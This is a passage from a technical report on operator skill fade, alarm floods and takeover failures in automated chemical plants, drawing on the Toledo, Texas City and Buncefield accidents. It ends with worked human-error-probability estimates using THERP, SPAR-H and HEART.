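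Crews also lose teamwork skills. In one experiment, teams got worse at coordinating and at keeping a shared picture of the situation, and the decline in members' individual skills did not fully explain this. Teams retained their skills best after a break if trainers had deliberately disrupted their routines during training, forcing them to find new ways to coordinate. Klostermann and colleagues found no studies of refresher training for whole teams on complex tasks.

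Refresher training is well established in aviation and shipping, but the chemical industry has no comparable standard. *What should I do now* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, 2025) reports trials of two short formats in the chemical industry. In the first, 24 trainee chemical technicians refreshed their emergency skills in a virtual-reality simulation. The researchers measured their performance at three points in time and found that they made fewer errors and responded faster after the training. In the second, 45 people played a game at work over three sessions to improve their teamwork skills, and afterwards they were more aware of these skills and used them more.

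These are rare results from outside university laboratories, but both studies were small. The technicians in the virtual-reality study were still in training, so it provides little evidence on whether half an hour in a headset would restore a skill an experienced operator last used three years ago. The teamwork study compared people before and after the sessions, and some of the gain may have come from participants learning what the researchers were looking for.

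### What the remedies cost

Running the unit without APC is the most direct way to practise, and it needs no new equipment. Strobhar calls it very expensive training, because the company loses whatever APC would have earned. He suggests that turning APC off for an hour in a shift might work better than turning it off for a week at a time. To estimate the difference in cost, suppose four crews share a console and each works 42 hours a week in 12-hour shifts.

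| Manual running | Share of APC's benefit lost | Longest gap in an operator's practice |
|---|---|---|
| One week in four | 25% | At least three weeks |
| One hour in every shift | 8% | The operator's days off |
| One hour per crew per week | 2.4% | About a week |

The week in four costs about ten times as much as the weekly hour. It also leaves a three-week gap, and Henry's students lost half their accuracy in less time than that. Shorter, more frequent sessions therefore look better on both counts, although nobody appears to have tested any of these schedules. One hour may be too short on a column that takes most of an hour to respond to a single move. Two or three hours per crew per week would still cost much less than a week in four.

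Managers also need to know which skills operators practise when the automation is off. With APC off, the basic PID loops still move the valves, and the operator only chooses the set points. At Yokkaichi, stopping the AI means moving two valves by hand. In either case, a company would normally choose a calm day for the exercise, so operators would practise controlling a column that is already steady. They would not practise handling a start-up or a loss of cooling water, when they are more likely to need the skill.

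Simulators let operators rehearse those events without risk to the plant. They also have the best experimental support, because the practice that worked best at Bochum took place on a simulator, though only with students and over a few weeks. The main drawback is the cost of building a simulator and updating it whenever the plant changes.

A company may not need a full replica of its control room. In Chemical Processing's *6 Training Myths that Sabotage Operator Performance*, Strobhar argues that practising an entire task often brings operators little benefit, and that trainers should concentrate on the critical parts and give feedback on them. An operator could practise cutting the steam after a loss of cooling six times in the hour that one complete start-up might take. The review by Klostermann and colleagues found that, for retaining complex skills, realistic-looking equipment mattered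 less than whether trainees could relate the exercise to how the real task works. A plant that trains an AI controller by reinforcement learning already has a process model, and adding operator screens to it should cost less than building a simulator from scratch.

A crew usually knows the date of a planned start-up, so it can schedule simulator practice in the days beforehand. A few runs may restore much of the lost skill, since the students who had no refresher caught up by their third attempt. Nobody can schedule practice just before an unexpected failure, so operators also need regular sessions throughout the year. These should cover the few tasks they would have to begin before anyone could find the procedure or call for help.

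Rehearsal without a simulator is cheaper than practice on one but less effective. Averaged over the three Bochum experiments, students made 61% of the possible mistakes with no refresher, 48% after symbolic rehearsal with computer exercises and 32% after practice, so rehearsal gave a little under half the benefit of practice. It seems best suited to learning the order of steps, but it can't give an operator much feel for how quickly the level rises after a cut in steam.

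Decision-making exercises can be just as simple. The Center for Operator Performance and the consultancy Klein Associates adapted a military format to process plants, and the trade magazine Control Design reports that the exercises needed only an occasional hour at the start of a shift. The crew might get the readings from the clogged condenser one at a time and say what they would check next. This gives them practice in diagnosis, which they don't get from running a steady column by hand.

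Chemical Processing's *The Missing Step in Operator Training* (2025) recommends micro-training, which means very short training sessions, and having operators teach one another. There is some evidence for peer teaching. In studies that Klostermann and colleagues reviewed, people who tutored others on a complex task retained more of it. The case for sending operators short videos, which Strobhar has also proposed, is weaker. In one experiment, watching videos of good and bad performance did not slow the loss of skill, although it helped people deal with an unfamiliar situation. Videos that pause for the operator to say what to do next might work better.

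Strobhar also wants better displays for APC, since engineers designed most of the existing ones for themselves. A good display could help operators understand what the software is doing, but it is more doubtful that it can preserve a skill. Klostermann and colleagues describe experiments with gaze guiding, in which the screen directs people's attention to the information they need for the next step. People produced more and made fewer errors with this help, but their underlying skill still declined. The benefit therefore depends on the display working and on its designers having foreseen the situation.

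In 2023 Strobhar said that the Center would test whether simulators, micro-learning and new displays could counter the loss that Henry had measured. It does not appear to have published the results. Until it does, the strongest case is for regular simulator practice on a few critical tasks. A plant without a simulator could combine a short weekly period of manual running with decision exercises.

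### Skill loss caused by AI

Nobody appears to have published field evidence that AI has reduced operators' skill in a process plant. The nearest case comes from medicine, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). When doctors at four Polish centres worked without AI, they detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they had begun to use it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may account for part of the fall, and spotting a growth on a screen is a different skill from stabilising a process column by hand.

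The APC study is probably a better guide to AI controllers, because in both cases the software takes over a decision the operator used to make. The loss could be greater with AI, since an operator whose APC is on 86% of the time still spends about one hour in seven without it, whereas the Yokkaichi controller ran for five weeks without a manual takeover. A more reliable controller gives operators less unplanned practice, so the company has to arrange more practice for them.

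Operators with an AI adviser still move the valves themselves, so they may keep their manual skill, but their skill at diagnosis is at risk. Running the controller in manual for an hour would not help with diagnosis. Switching off the adviser for an hour might, if the crew had a fault to diagnose. A real plant usually won't have a fault during that hour, so this practice also belongs on a simulator or in a decision exercise.

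AI could also leave new operators without skills that their older colleagues once had. Strobhar describes APC as a possible way to make up for the loss of retiring experts, much as suppliers describe AI. He adds that if a company relies on APC alone, its new operators will fall short when the APC is off, and he quotes an operator's remark that "APC makes good operators better and bad operators worse." That is only one person's impression, but there is a plausible reason for it. An operator who already understands the column can use the spare time to study how the software runs it, while a beginner may see only that the level stays where it should.

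If Yokkaichi's crew now includes both newcomers and people who used to adjust the two valves by hand, the plant would be a good place to find out. Researchers could ask both groups to hold the level on a simulator, and record how well they did on the first attempt and how many attempts they needed to become steady. If the veterans recovered within a few tries, short refreshers would probably be enough, but if the newcomers did not become steady that quickly, they would need a full course in manual control. A company that is about to install a similar controller could test its operators before switching it on and again every few months afterward.

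## How these failures combined in plant accidents

In four well-known accidents, at Milford Haven in 1994, Texas City and Buncefield in 2005, and Toledo in 2022, liquid kept flowing into a vessel that was already full, and the people in charge did not know it. Keeping liquid at a set level is one of the most ordinary automated tasks, so these accidents are a reasonable test of how much complacency, poor takeover and skill fade matter in real plants.

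Operators can check a level without trusting the level gauge, because the volume of liquid in a vessel, V, changes at the rate

dV/dt = flow in − flow out

If ten cubic metres an hour go into a vessel and nothing comes out, the vessel is filling, whatever its gauge reads. To blame complacency, an investigator would have to show that the operators could have compared the flows, that they should have done so by then, and that they didn't because the automation had always worked.

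### Misleading readings at three plants

At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, a lightning storm upset several units. Liquid then kept flowing into a column whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The excess liquid ended up in the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas, and a pipe there broke. The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* reports that two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes, none ranked by priority. At one every 2.4 seconds, the alarms came too fast for the operators to read, let alone act on.

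These operators had been fighting an upset for hours, so they were not neglecting a quiet plant. Their failure to work out the state of the column is a takeover problem, but even a crew that had run the plant by hand the day before would probably have failed when faced with a false valve position reading and a flood of alarms.

Texas City is mainly a case of misleading instruments. The explosion at this BP refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated it, and its *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) compares it with the later accident at Toledo. During a start-up after maintenance, a tower filled with flammable liquid while the valve at its base was closed. The level gauge had the wrong calibration for that liquid, and no screen compared the flow into the tower with the flow out. The tower's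 high-level alarm was on throughout the start-up, but this was not unusual because crews often filled the tower above the gauge's range on purpose. The liquid overflowed into a drum whose own high-level alarm never sounded.

Over-reliance on automatic control explains little here, because operators do much of a start-up by hand. The crews had learned to ignore an alarm that was always on, much as people stop checking a controller that always works. They were probably also tired from long runs of 12-hour shifts. The comparison provides no evidence on whether anyone had lost a skill.

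The accident at the Buncefield fuel depot in England comes closest to the pattern in the complacency experiments. A gauge stuck while a pipeline was filling a petrol tank, so the alarms that depended on the gauge did not sound. An independent switch that should have stopped the flow also failed, and the overflowing petrol formed a cloud that exploded. The screen would have shown a constant level while the tank was filling, which operators could have noticed by checking it regularly.

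The missed reading alone does not show that the staff were complacent. The gauge had also stuck several times in the preceding months, which was a reason for staff to check it more often and for managers to repair it. Staff may well have been relying on the alarm and the switch, but a depot installs both so that safety does not depend on someone watching the level all night.

### A day of upsets at Toledo

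The accident at the Toledo refinery in Ohio has the fullest record. It began on the evening of 19 September 2022, when an operator partly closed the valve that drains water from a drum at the top of the crude tower, a large distillation column. The drum collects water and naphtha, a flammable liquid used to make petrol. The water settles at the bottom, and the naphtha leaves through a raised pipe.

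The water level on the screen rose to 69% and stopped there. A new instrument, in service for about six weeks, read 69% when the water reached the top of the raised pipe, whereas the old one would have read 100%. Nobody had told the operators about the change, so they had good reason to think there was room left while water was spilling into the naphtha.

Downstream, the automatic level controllers worked as designed. Each opened its valve to remove the extra liquid, which passed the disturbance to the next vessel, until the pressure opened two relief valves. One of these valves shook the pipework so violently that a drain line broke off at 8:12 the next morning. The crew shut down the leaking unit, which normally took most of the tower's naphtha, but kept the tower running. That day, the tower's pressure rose high enough to open relief valves at least 11 times.

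In the afternoon, managers and engineers considered shutting the tower down or recirculating oil through it without fresh feed, but decided against both. One of them wrote a summary of the meeting but never sent it, and the night crew took over at about 4:30 p.m. without that guidance.

| Time (p.m.) | In the plant | What the operators did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 4:56–5:10 | Light crude falls from 32% of the feed to nothing, and a pump automatically makes up the flow with heavy crude | An operator cuts the light crude to reduce the amount of naphtha |
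| 5:40 | The sudden change of feed has upset the tower, and its overhead drum goes from 65% to 89% full in under two minutes | They fear that an overflow will trip a compressor |
| 5:41 | Naphtha flows into a second tower, which is out of service | They think it can hold the excess, and do not know that the day shift closed its outlet |
| 6:09–6:10 | The second tower overflows into a drum that normally holds only fuel gas, and the drum's alarm sounds | They are dealing with dozens of other alarms |
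| 6:17 | Outside workers start draining the drum | Most of them take the liquid for a mixture of water and amine |
| 6:20 | Naphtha reaches a furnace | The control room still does not know where the liquid is coming from |
| 6:46 | Naphtha vapour ignites | Two workers have been releasing the liquid onto the ground |
| 7:04 | Naphtha stops flowing to the second tower | An operator identifies the source and closes the valve |

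The two workers, who were brothers, died of their burns. They had no written procedure for a high level in this drum, and the control room had told the outside crew to drain it as fast as they could. The line to the closed flare system could carry only about half of what was coming into the drum.

The drum's instruments also misled people. One of its two level gauges calculated depth from the weight of the liquid and was calibrated for amine and water. Naphtha is lighter, so with the drum full this gauge should have read roughly 0.72/0.998, or 72%. It levelled off at about 67%, too low to set off its highest alarm. When workers opened a small valve beside it, the reading fell to zero, as if the drum were emptying. The other gauge used radar, which does not depend on density, and read full. The gap between the two readings was a sign that the liquid was a hydrocarbon, and the refinery has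 since added an alarm for that gap.

### Which explanation fits Toledo

Some evidence indicates that operators checked less on the first night. The water level rose for hours and then stopped while the outlet valve was still partly closed, which suggests that water was escaping by another route. Someone who plotted the level might have noticed. But the new instrument had the wrong scale, which explains the failure to notice just as well. By the following evening the operators were not relying on the automation, and one recalled that almost everything was in manual.

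The takeover was poor because the night shift had just arrived and was out of the loop. Within half an hour, it made the feed change that set off the last upset. Passive monitoring of automatic controls was not the cause, since the day shift had been actively involved for hours. In *Managing Human Reliability*, Bullemer and Reising describe a 1993–94 study of five process plants that had already found that poor communication between shifts often led operators to undo the previous shift's work.

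Automation did play a part in that last upset. The operator cut the light crude to reduce naphtha, but the control system added heavy crude to keep the total feed constant. The tower then received a very different mixture at the same rate. This resembles the column whose advanced process control restores steam that an operator has just cut. The CSB does not say whether the operator expected the pump to speed up.

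Skill fade is harder to find. One of the two board operators, who run the plant from the control room, had worked there alone for less than a month, while the other had six years' experience. The CSB found that people often qualified for this job with little or no practice in handling upsets, and the unit had no simulator, so the newer operator may never have learned to handle them. The US workplace safety regulator also warned BP that rotating operators through several jobs could reduce their expertise on each unit. That may be closer to skill fade, but the cause is the rota rather than the automation.

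Understaffing and fatigue do not explain much either. Two people were at a control-room desk that normally had one, and they were about two hours into their shift. One of the men who died, a trainee, had stayed on from a day shift that began at about 4:30 a.m. He may have been tired, but the CSB does not list fatigue among the causes.

The accident is also a reason not to treat automation as the main hazard. The engineers who designed the second tower's unit identified an automatic control that would have closed the naphtha valve when the tower got too full. The refinery never installed it and relied on alarms and operators instead. With that control, the operators' mistake at 5:41 would probably have led only to some lost production.

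### What the alarm flood explains

Engineers commonly define an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. The Toledo desk recorded 3,712 in the 12 hours up to the fire, an average of about 52 every ten minutes. If an operator needed 30 seconds to read and interpret each alarm (an invented figure), those 52 alarms would take 26 minutes, so even two people sharing the work would fall steadily further behind.

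The CSB concluded that the flood of alarms contributed to the accident by delaying and distracting the operators. The fuel gas drum's alarm sounded at 6:10, but the operators didn't call the outside crew to drain the drum until six or seven minutes later. A faster call might not have helped much, because naphtha would have kept coming in unless somebody realised where it was coming from.

The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was a strong clue. It indicated high flow from the second tower's unit to the fuel gas drum, and at one point it sounded 22 times in a minute, but nobody appears to have acted on it. An operator had also temporarily silenced the second tower's two high-level alarms. With fewer alarms the crew might have made the connection, although the flood of alarms cannot explain the original decision to open the valve.

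A missing alarm also did harm. Seven minutes before the fire, a gas detector near the drum measured the lowest concentration at which the vapour can burn. Its horn sounded outside, but a configuration error had disabled the alarm in the control room. The reading was still available on the control room screen, but the CSB found no sign that anyone noticed it. This looks like an error of omission. Few operators would check a reading without being prompted while they were dealing with dozens of alarms.

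Plants can overlook alarm floods because they average them over long periods. The common industry target allows a flood for about 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days. That is 7.2 hours a month, all of which could fall on one crew in one shift. The Toledo refinery was well within the target in January and February 2022. Six repeating alarms produced nearly half of the 765 that sounded in the last 75 minutes. Simple settings that stop an alarm from repeating while a reading hovers around its limit would have removed many of the repeats. The refinery now reviews floods daily as well as monthly, and the CSB has closed its recommendation on them.

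### The pattern in 325 French accidents

Four famous disasters are a poor guide to what usually goes wrong. The French Ministry of Ecology studied a much larger group from its ARIA database of industrial accidents, up to the end of 2012. Analysts searched the summaries by keyword for accidents involving the processing part of an automated system, meaning its computers, programs and screens and the people who supervise them. They kept the 325 cases in which this part, or the lack of such automation, had caused the accident or made it worse. Over half were in the chemical industry.

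In 50 of the 325 accidents, the problem was missing or incomplete automation. In the other 275, something in the system failed. The analysts attributed 173 of these mainly to errors by control-room operators and 102 to faulty components. More than half of the accidents happened outside normal operation, for instance during maintenance or a restart.

About 70% of the operators' errors consisted of reacting late or not at all, but the causes suggest that the problem was often missing information rather than complacency. In half of the cases the operator did not perceive the information, and in nearly 80% of those it was unavailable because an instrument had failed or nobody had planned to display it. So in roughly 40% of all the cases blamed on operators, they could not have seen the information they needed.

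Misinterpretation accounted for over a quarter of the errors, and wrong decisions for a small share. Most of the wrong decisions came from distrust of the automation, and fewer from overconfidence. Distrust led an operator at a power station in 2009 to override two high-level alarms and continue a fuel transfer, and 22 cubic metres of oil overflowed. Overconfidence led to a release at a chemical works in 2007, where operators trusted a weighing scale that showed room in a tank and disregarded repeated pressure alarms.

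Distrust is not necessarily the greater danger in general, because the analysts counted overconfidence only where it led to a bad decision and put some cases of reduced checking under other headings. The clearest of these cases is a fire at a power station in 2002. After the company automated the start-up of a turbine, staff gradually gave up the rounds on which they used to check temperatures and listen for vibration. The oil then overheated for about 12 hours before anyone noticed. The analysts classed it as a case of operators being out of touch with the process, which is a form of misinterpretation in their scheme.

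Distrust can also be a reasonable response to bad alarms. At a French refinery in 2011, new level sensors kept giving false alarms in cold weather. The operator could not pick out the real one, and 1,000 cubic metres of fuel oil overflowed. Encouraging operators to trust such alarms more would make sense only after the sensors were fixed.

The review shows the variety of causes, but it cannot give an error rate because it has no figure for how often operators faced similar situations and coped. The keyword search depends on what the writer of each summary chose to include, and the ministry notes that some industries report more fully than others.

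### Rescues that leave little trace

People also prevent accidents, but these cases seldom enter accident files. *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed* (Lackman and Söderlund, 2013) describes two at nuclear power stations. In one, at Vandellós in Spain in 1989, a turbine failure started a fire that melted the compressed-air pipes, so most of the air-driven valves stopped working. Sea water flooded part of the reactor building. The carbon dioxide that cooled the reactor came within 5°C of the temperature at which all cooling could have been lost. Operators kept two circulation fans running and turned the valves by hand, and by the next day they had restored heat removal.

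At Forsmark in Sweden in 2006, a short circuit outside the plant sent a surge through its power supply. The reactor began to shut down automatically, but two of the four emergency diesel generators failed to connect, and the operators could no longer see whether the control rods had gone in. After 22 minutes they connected the two generators manually, which restored the readings. The investigators concluded that a meltdown would have been likely if all four supplies had failed, rather than two, and nobody had intervened for eight hours.

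In both nuclear events, the operators had equipment that let them act when the automation could not, such as handwheels on the valves. They also had more time than the crew at Toledo, where naphtha overflowed into the fuel gas drum 28 minutes after the valve opened and reached a furnace 11 minutes later. The nuclear events therefore show that people can recover from failures nobody planned for, but not how often a refinery crew would do so.

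Lackman and Söderlund chose these cases because they ended well, so their sample is as one-sided as a collection of accident reports. They heard many stories of process operators stopping trouble early but found hardly any written records of them. They suggest that researchers watch people at work instead of waiting for reports.

On the morning of the Toledo accident, a leak released about 63,600 pounds of naphtha, nearly three times as much as the evening release. Outside operators sprayed it with water, which probably prevented a fire. In 2019, operators had opened the same valve during another upset and sent naphtha into the same drum, but they cut the flow before it reached the furnaces. This was the refinery's best warning, but because the operators had coped, the investigation that followed dealt with a blockage elsewhere in the unit and recommended nothing to prevent another overflow.

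### What accident reports leave out

Staff decide what goes into an incident report, and they may protect one another. In the five-plant study that Bullemer and Reising describe, incident reports attributed an average of 42% of abnormal situations to people and their working conditions, while an industry report from the same period put the share of human error as high as 80–85%. The researchers found that staff were reluctant to name people as a cause. The opposite bias is also common, because an investigator who knows the outcome can easily see a missed signal as carelessness.

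Plant records are often least reliable during upsets and accidents, when they matter most. Alarm logs in the early 1990s lost information during alarm floods, and operators found it hard to tell a failed instrument from a real upset. At Toledo in 2022, the plant's data system did not store the readings from the fuel gas drum's radar gauge, and the control-room operators' shift log was missing.

Skill fade leaves even less evidence. An accident report may record that an operator moved a valve too far, but seldom when that person last did the task by hand. In interviews for the five-plant study, several operators said it was difficult to keep up their knowledge of how to control the process when advanced control was running. An accident report would rarely include such remarks.

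AI could make the causes still harder to trace. Suppose a language model recommends opening a valve, the operator agrees and a vessel overflows. A database that sorts accidents by immediate cause might record this as a wrong decision by the operator. To find the model's part, investigators would need the exact advice, the data behind it and the version of the model in use. Asking the model again might produce a different answer. An AI controller might make an odd series of valve movements that ends in an automatic shutdown, which the plant could log simply as lost production. A lack of any mention of AI in accident files would therefore be weak evidence that AI had played no part in upsets.

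Plants that use AI could keep a better record by saving the AI's advice and noting each time an operator rejects it or takes over, even when nothing goes wrong. At Yokkaichi, the operators' phone calls about stopping the AI would have added several entries in the first five weeks.

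## How a human error probability is calculated

Analysts can't get an error rate from accident files, so they usually estimate it from a description of the task, using a family of methods called human reliability analysis (HRA). As Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) explain in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, the analyst generally starts with a standard probability for the type of task and adjusts it for the conditions in which people do it. These conditions, which many methods call performance shaping factors, include the time available, the operator's training and the quality of the displays.

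The arithmetic is simple, but the judgements that go into it can change the answer a great deal, as working one case by several methods shows.

### Defining the failure

Suppose a debutaniser, the kind of column that Henry's students learned to run, is operating under advanced process control (APC). The transmitter that measures the liquid level at the bottom is drifting and reads too low. The level controller closes the outlet valve a little to bring the reading back to its target, so the real level rises. After some hours, liquid covers the lowest trays. Butane that should have boiled off stays in the liquid, the temperature near the bottom falls, and an independent temperature sensor sets off an alarm.

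By then the column is flooding, meaning liquid is collecting on the trays faster than it can drain. If the column has room for another 10 cubic metres and liquid is building up at 40 cubic metres an hour, it will reach the pipe at the top in 15 minutes. Before then, the operator has to work out that the level reading is wrong and cut the feed by hand.

The symptoms are misleading because a low temperature could also mean too little steam, and the level on the screen looks normal. An operator who adds steam will push more vapour up through the flooded trays and worsen the flooding. The best clue is that more liquid is entering the column than leaving it.

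Analysts call the failure of a required task a human failure event, and they must define it precisely before estimating its probability. Here the event is that the operator does not cut the feed within 15 minutes of the temperature alarm. The human error probability (HEP) therefore covers only the response to the alarm and leaves out the hours of drift beforehand. Complacency in those hours affects how often the alarm sounds, because an operator who had noticed the outlet valve closing would not have faced the alarm.

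The NRC, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published a manual in 2022 for its own method, IDHEAS-ECA (the Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment). Analysts who follow it write down the story of the event, the cue that starts the task, the point at which it ends, the relevant procedures and the time available. They then consider which kinds of thinking and action the task requires. For the debutaniser, the main ones are these:

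| Step | What the operator has to do | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice the temperature alarm | Dismisses it as a nuisance alarm |
| Diagnosis | Realise that the level reading is wrong and the column is filling | Blames a shortage of steam |
| Decision | Choose to cut the feed, at the cost of some production | Waits to see whether the temperature recovers |
| Action | Take the feed controller off APC and close the valve | Lowers the set point while APC still controls it |

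The NRC calls diagnosis "understanding," and its method has a fifth category for coordination between teams. The example doesn't need that category because nobody outside the control room has to help with the feed valve.

### THERP's base probabilities

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is the oldest method in common use. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set it out in a 1983 handbook for nuclear power plants. An analyst using THERP breaks a task into small acts and looks up an error probability for each one. For example, the handbook gives 0.003 for choosing the wrong control from a group of similar controls distinguished only by their labels.

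THERP estimates the probability of a failed diagnosis mainly from the time available. Its standard estimate of the probability that a control-room crew has not diagnosed an abnormal event is 0.1 at 10 minutes after the alarm and 0.01 at 20 minutes. If closing the debutaniser's feed valve takes three minutes, the operator has 12 minutes left for diagnosis, and interpolating between the two values gives a probability of about 0.06.

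The curve gives a quick answer, but it is based on judgements about nuclear crews and does not distinguish a clear fault from a confusing one. Analysts can adjust the result for conditions such as stress. Skogstad and colleagues point out that people still use THERP's numbers in other industries and with technology that control rooms did not have in 1983.

### SPAR-H and its eight factors

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis) is a simpler method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC. It has only two base probabilities, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Diagnosis here covers all the thinking, from reading the instruments to deciding what to do. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) tells analysts to include both diagnosis and action unless they can justify leaving one out, because people rarely act without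 thinking first.

The analyst then multiplies each base probability by eight factors. The worksheets in the method's 2005 manual give these values for diagnosis:

| Factor | Multipliers other than 1 | Rating for a trained operator |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 10 if barely adequate, 0.1 or 0.01 if ample | 1 |
| Stress | 2 if high, 5 if extreme | 2 |
| Complexity | 0.1 if the diagnosis is obvious, 2 if moderate, 5 if high | 2 |
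| Experience and training | 0.5 if high, 10 if low | 1 |
| Procedures | From 0.5 if they aid diagnosis to 50 if there are none | 1 |
| Displays and controls | 0.5 if good, 10 if poor, 50 if missing or misleading | 1 |
| Fitness for duty | 5 if degraded | 1 |
| Work processes | 0.8 if good, 2 if poor | 1 |

Too little time, or an operator who is unfit to do the task, makes failure certain.

The analyst cannot lower the error probability for the debutaniser because of spare time. Suppose an average operator needs about six minutes for the diagnosis and three for the action. The 12 minutes available for diagnosis are then twice what the operator needs, but SPAR-H allows the reduction only when more than 30 minutes are available.

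Complexity is moderate because the temperature and level readings conflict and APC is moving several set points at once. Stress is high because the operator is facing an unexpected alarm and a threat to the plant. The calculation for diagnosis is

0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04

The stress also doubles the probability of a slip in the action, to 0.002, so the total is 0.042, or about 0.04. On this estimate, a trained operator without an advisory system fails about once in 25 such alarms.

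Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one difficulty twice. If the conflicting readings were the only reason for the stress, an analyst should count either stress or complexity, but not both, and the estimate for diagnosis would fall to 0.02. The threat to the plant is a separate reason for stress, so both factors seem justified here, but another analyst could reasonably disagree.

Now suppose the operator is new. Low training multiplies the diagnosis probability by ten, and the three adverse factors together by 40. Multiplying 0.01 by 40 gives 0.40, but with a few more factors such a product could exceed one, which is impossible for a probability. When there are three or more adverse factors, analysts therefore use a corrected formula, where b is the base probability and C the product of the multipliers:

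HEP = bC / (b(C − 1) + 1)

With b = 0.01 and C = 40, this is 0.4/1.39, or about 0.29. Adding the action part, where low training has a multiplier of three, does not change the result at two decimal places.

The formula multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability, so the resulting probability stays below one however large the multiplier is. For example, a probability of 0.01 is odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 40 gives odds of 40 to 99, which is a probability of 40/139, or about 0.29.

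Applying the correction only from the third factor onwards can lower the estimate when the task gets harder. If an operator faces misleading instruments and high stress, the multipliers are 50 and 2, and the diagnosis HEP is 0.01 × 100 = 1. Adding moderate complexity triggers the correction, and the estimate falls to 0.67. An analyst could avoid this by using the formula every time, which would hardly affect the trained operator's estimate (0.039 instead of 0.04). Whaley and colleagues introduce the formula for cases in which the result would be greater than one, and on that reading the new operator's 0.40 would need no correction.

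### Skill fade and the drifting transmitter in SPAR-H

The factor for low training applies to operators with less than about six months of relevant experience or training. A veteran who has not steadied the column by hand for three years has more experience than that, so the method does not clearly account for skill fade. Whaley and colleagues partly fill this gap by letting analysts rate training as low if it is too infrequent to keep important skills fresh. They also treat the six months as a guide, not a firm limit.

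Even so, the analyst has to choose between a factor of one and a factor of ten. The veteran's estimated error probability is then either 0.04, which assumes no skill has faded, or 0.29, which treats the veteran as a new operator. The right figure is probably in between, since a faded skill usually comes back within a few attempts, but this operator has time for only one.

The drifting transmitter causes a bigger problem because Whaley and colleagues include faulty instruments in the "missing or misleading" category, which carries a factor of 50. If the analyst also applies this factor, on top of those for high stress and moderate complexity, the estimate rises from 0.04 to 0.67. The analyst could argue for leaving it out because the temperature alarm and the flow readings are correct, so the operator can still get the information needed. But a normal-looking level reading might lead the operator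 to think that the column needs more steam.

The right choice depends on the screen, so an analyst who has never seen it can't choose sensibly. If the flows in and out appear beside the level, the operator has a fair chance of noticing that the level is wrong, and 0.04 is defensible. If the flows are on separate pages that operators seldom open, the larger figure may be more accurate.

In SPAR-H, analysts who don't know enough to rate a factor give it a value of one, the same as if they had checked and found nothing wrong. A company that keeps no record of when its operators last practised could therefore get a lower HEP than one whose records show that its operators are out of practice.

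The 2005 manual did not clearly explain where the SPAR-H multipliers came from. Boring and Blackman (2007) tried to do so in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*. Most of the values come from THERP. When SPAR-H and THERP give similar answers for the debutaniser, the agreement is therefore weaker support for those answers than it would be if the two methods had independent data.

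### The same case in HEART

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is a British method that J. C. Williams introduced in the 1980s. Its analysts choose from a short list of generic task types, each with its own base probability, and then from a list of 38 error-producing conditions. Each condition has a maximum effect, E. The analyst judges what proportion of that effect, A, applies in the case, from zero to one, and calculates

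HEP = base × Π[(E − 1)A + 1]

The symbol Π means that the analyst multiplies the terms for all the conditions together. If A is zero, a condition's term is one and it has no effect. If A is one, the term is E. For the debutaniser, three conditions seem relevant:

| Condition | E | A | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of time to detect and correct errors | 11 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
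| Prolonged inactivity | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Together they multiply the base by 2.53. The time condition applies only slightly, because the operator has enough time for one diagnosis but perhaps not for a second if the first is wrong.

The choice of task type matters far more. If the analyst classes this as a complex task that requires a high level of comprehension and skill, the base is 0.16 and the HEP is 0.40. If the analyst classes it as restoring a system to its original state by following procedures, with some checking, the base is 0.003 and the HEP is 0.008. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 50 for the same column and operator.

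The right description depends on whether the plant has a good alarm procedure. A procedure that tells the operator to compare the flows whenever the lower trays are cold would turn much of the diagnosis into a routine check. Without it, the operator has to reason from conflicting readings. Writing the procedure would take little effort, but it would not cut errors fiftyfold if operators seldom opened it.

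SPAR-H's 0.04 falls between the two HEART answers because the methods weight the same conditions differently. Complexity and time count for more in HEART. A complex task starts at 0.16 in HEART, whereas complexity in SPAR-H can raise a diagnosis from 0.01 to 0.05 at most, and the 15 minutes double the probability in HEART but count as normal in SPAR-H. Stress and inexperience count for more in SPAR-H. High stress is a factor of two, compared with at most 1.3 in HEART, and inexperience is a factor of ten, compared with at most three.

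HEART's factor for prolonged inactivity, which may seem the obvious place to account for automation, has only a small effect. It adds 10% to the HEP for the first half-hour of inactivity and 5% for each hour after that, so even a quiet 12-hour shift would not double it. The factor also covers only boredom on the day, not skill that has faded over months. SPAR-H analysts can put boredom under fitness for duty, where degraded fitness multiplies the HEP by five, a much larger increase than HEART gives for a dull shift.

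In HEART, skill fade fits better under unfamiliarity with a situation that is important but rare, for which E is 17. Because A can take any value up to one, the analyst can represent an operator somewhere between one whose skills are fresh and a complete novice, which SPAR-H does not allow. With A = 0.1, the term is 2.6, and the estimate rises from 0.008 to 0.02 for the procedural version and to 1.05 for the complex version. HEART has no correction for results above one, so the analyst has to treat them as certain failure. There is also no table for converting months without practice into a value of A.

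### Misunderstanding the fault and running out of time

An operator can diagnose the drifting transmitter correctly and still cut the feed two minutes too late. IDHEAS-ECA deals with this separately. In Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra's *The NRC's New Human Reliability Analysis Method IDHEAS-ECA*, Pc is the probability that the operator fails through an error of thinking or action, assuming there is enough time. Pt is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. The operator succeeds only by avoiding both, so

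HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

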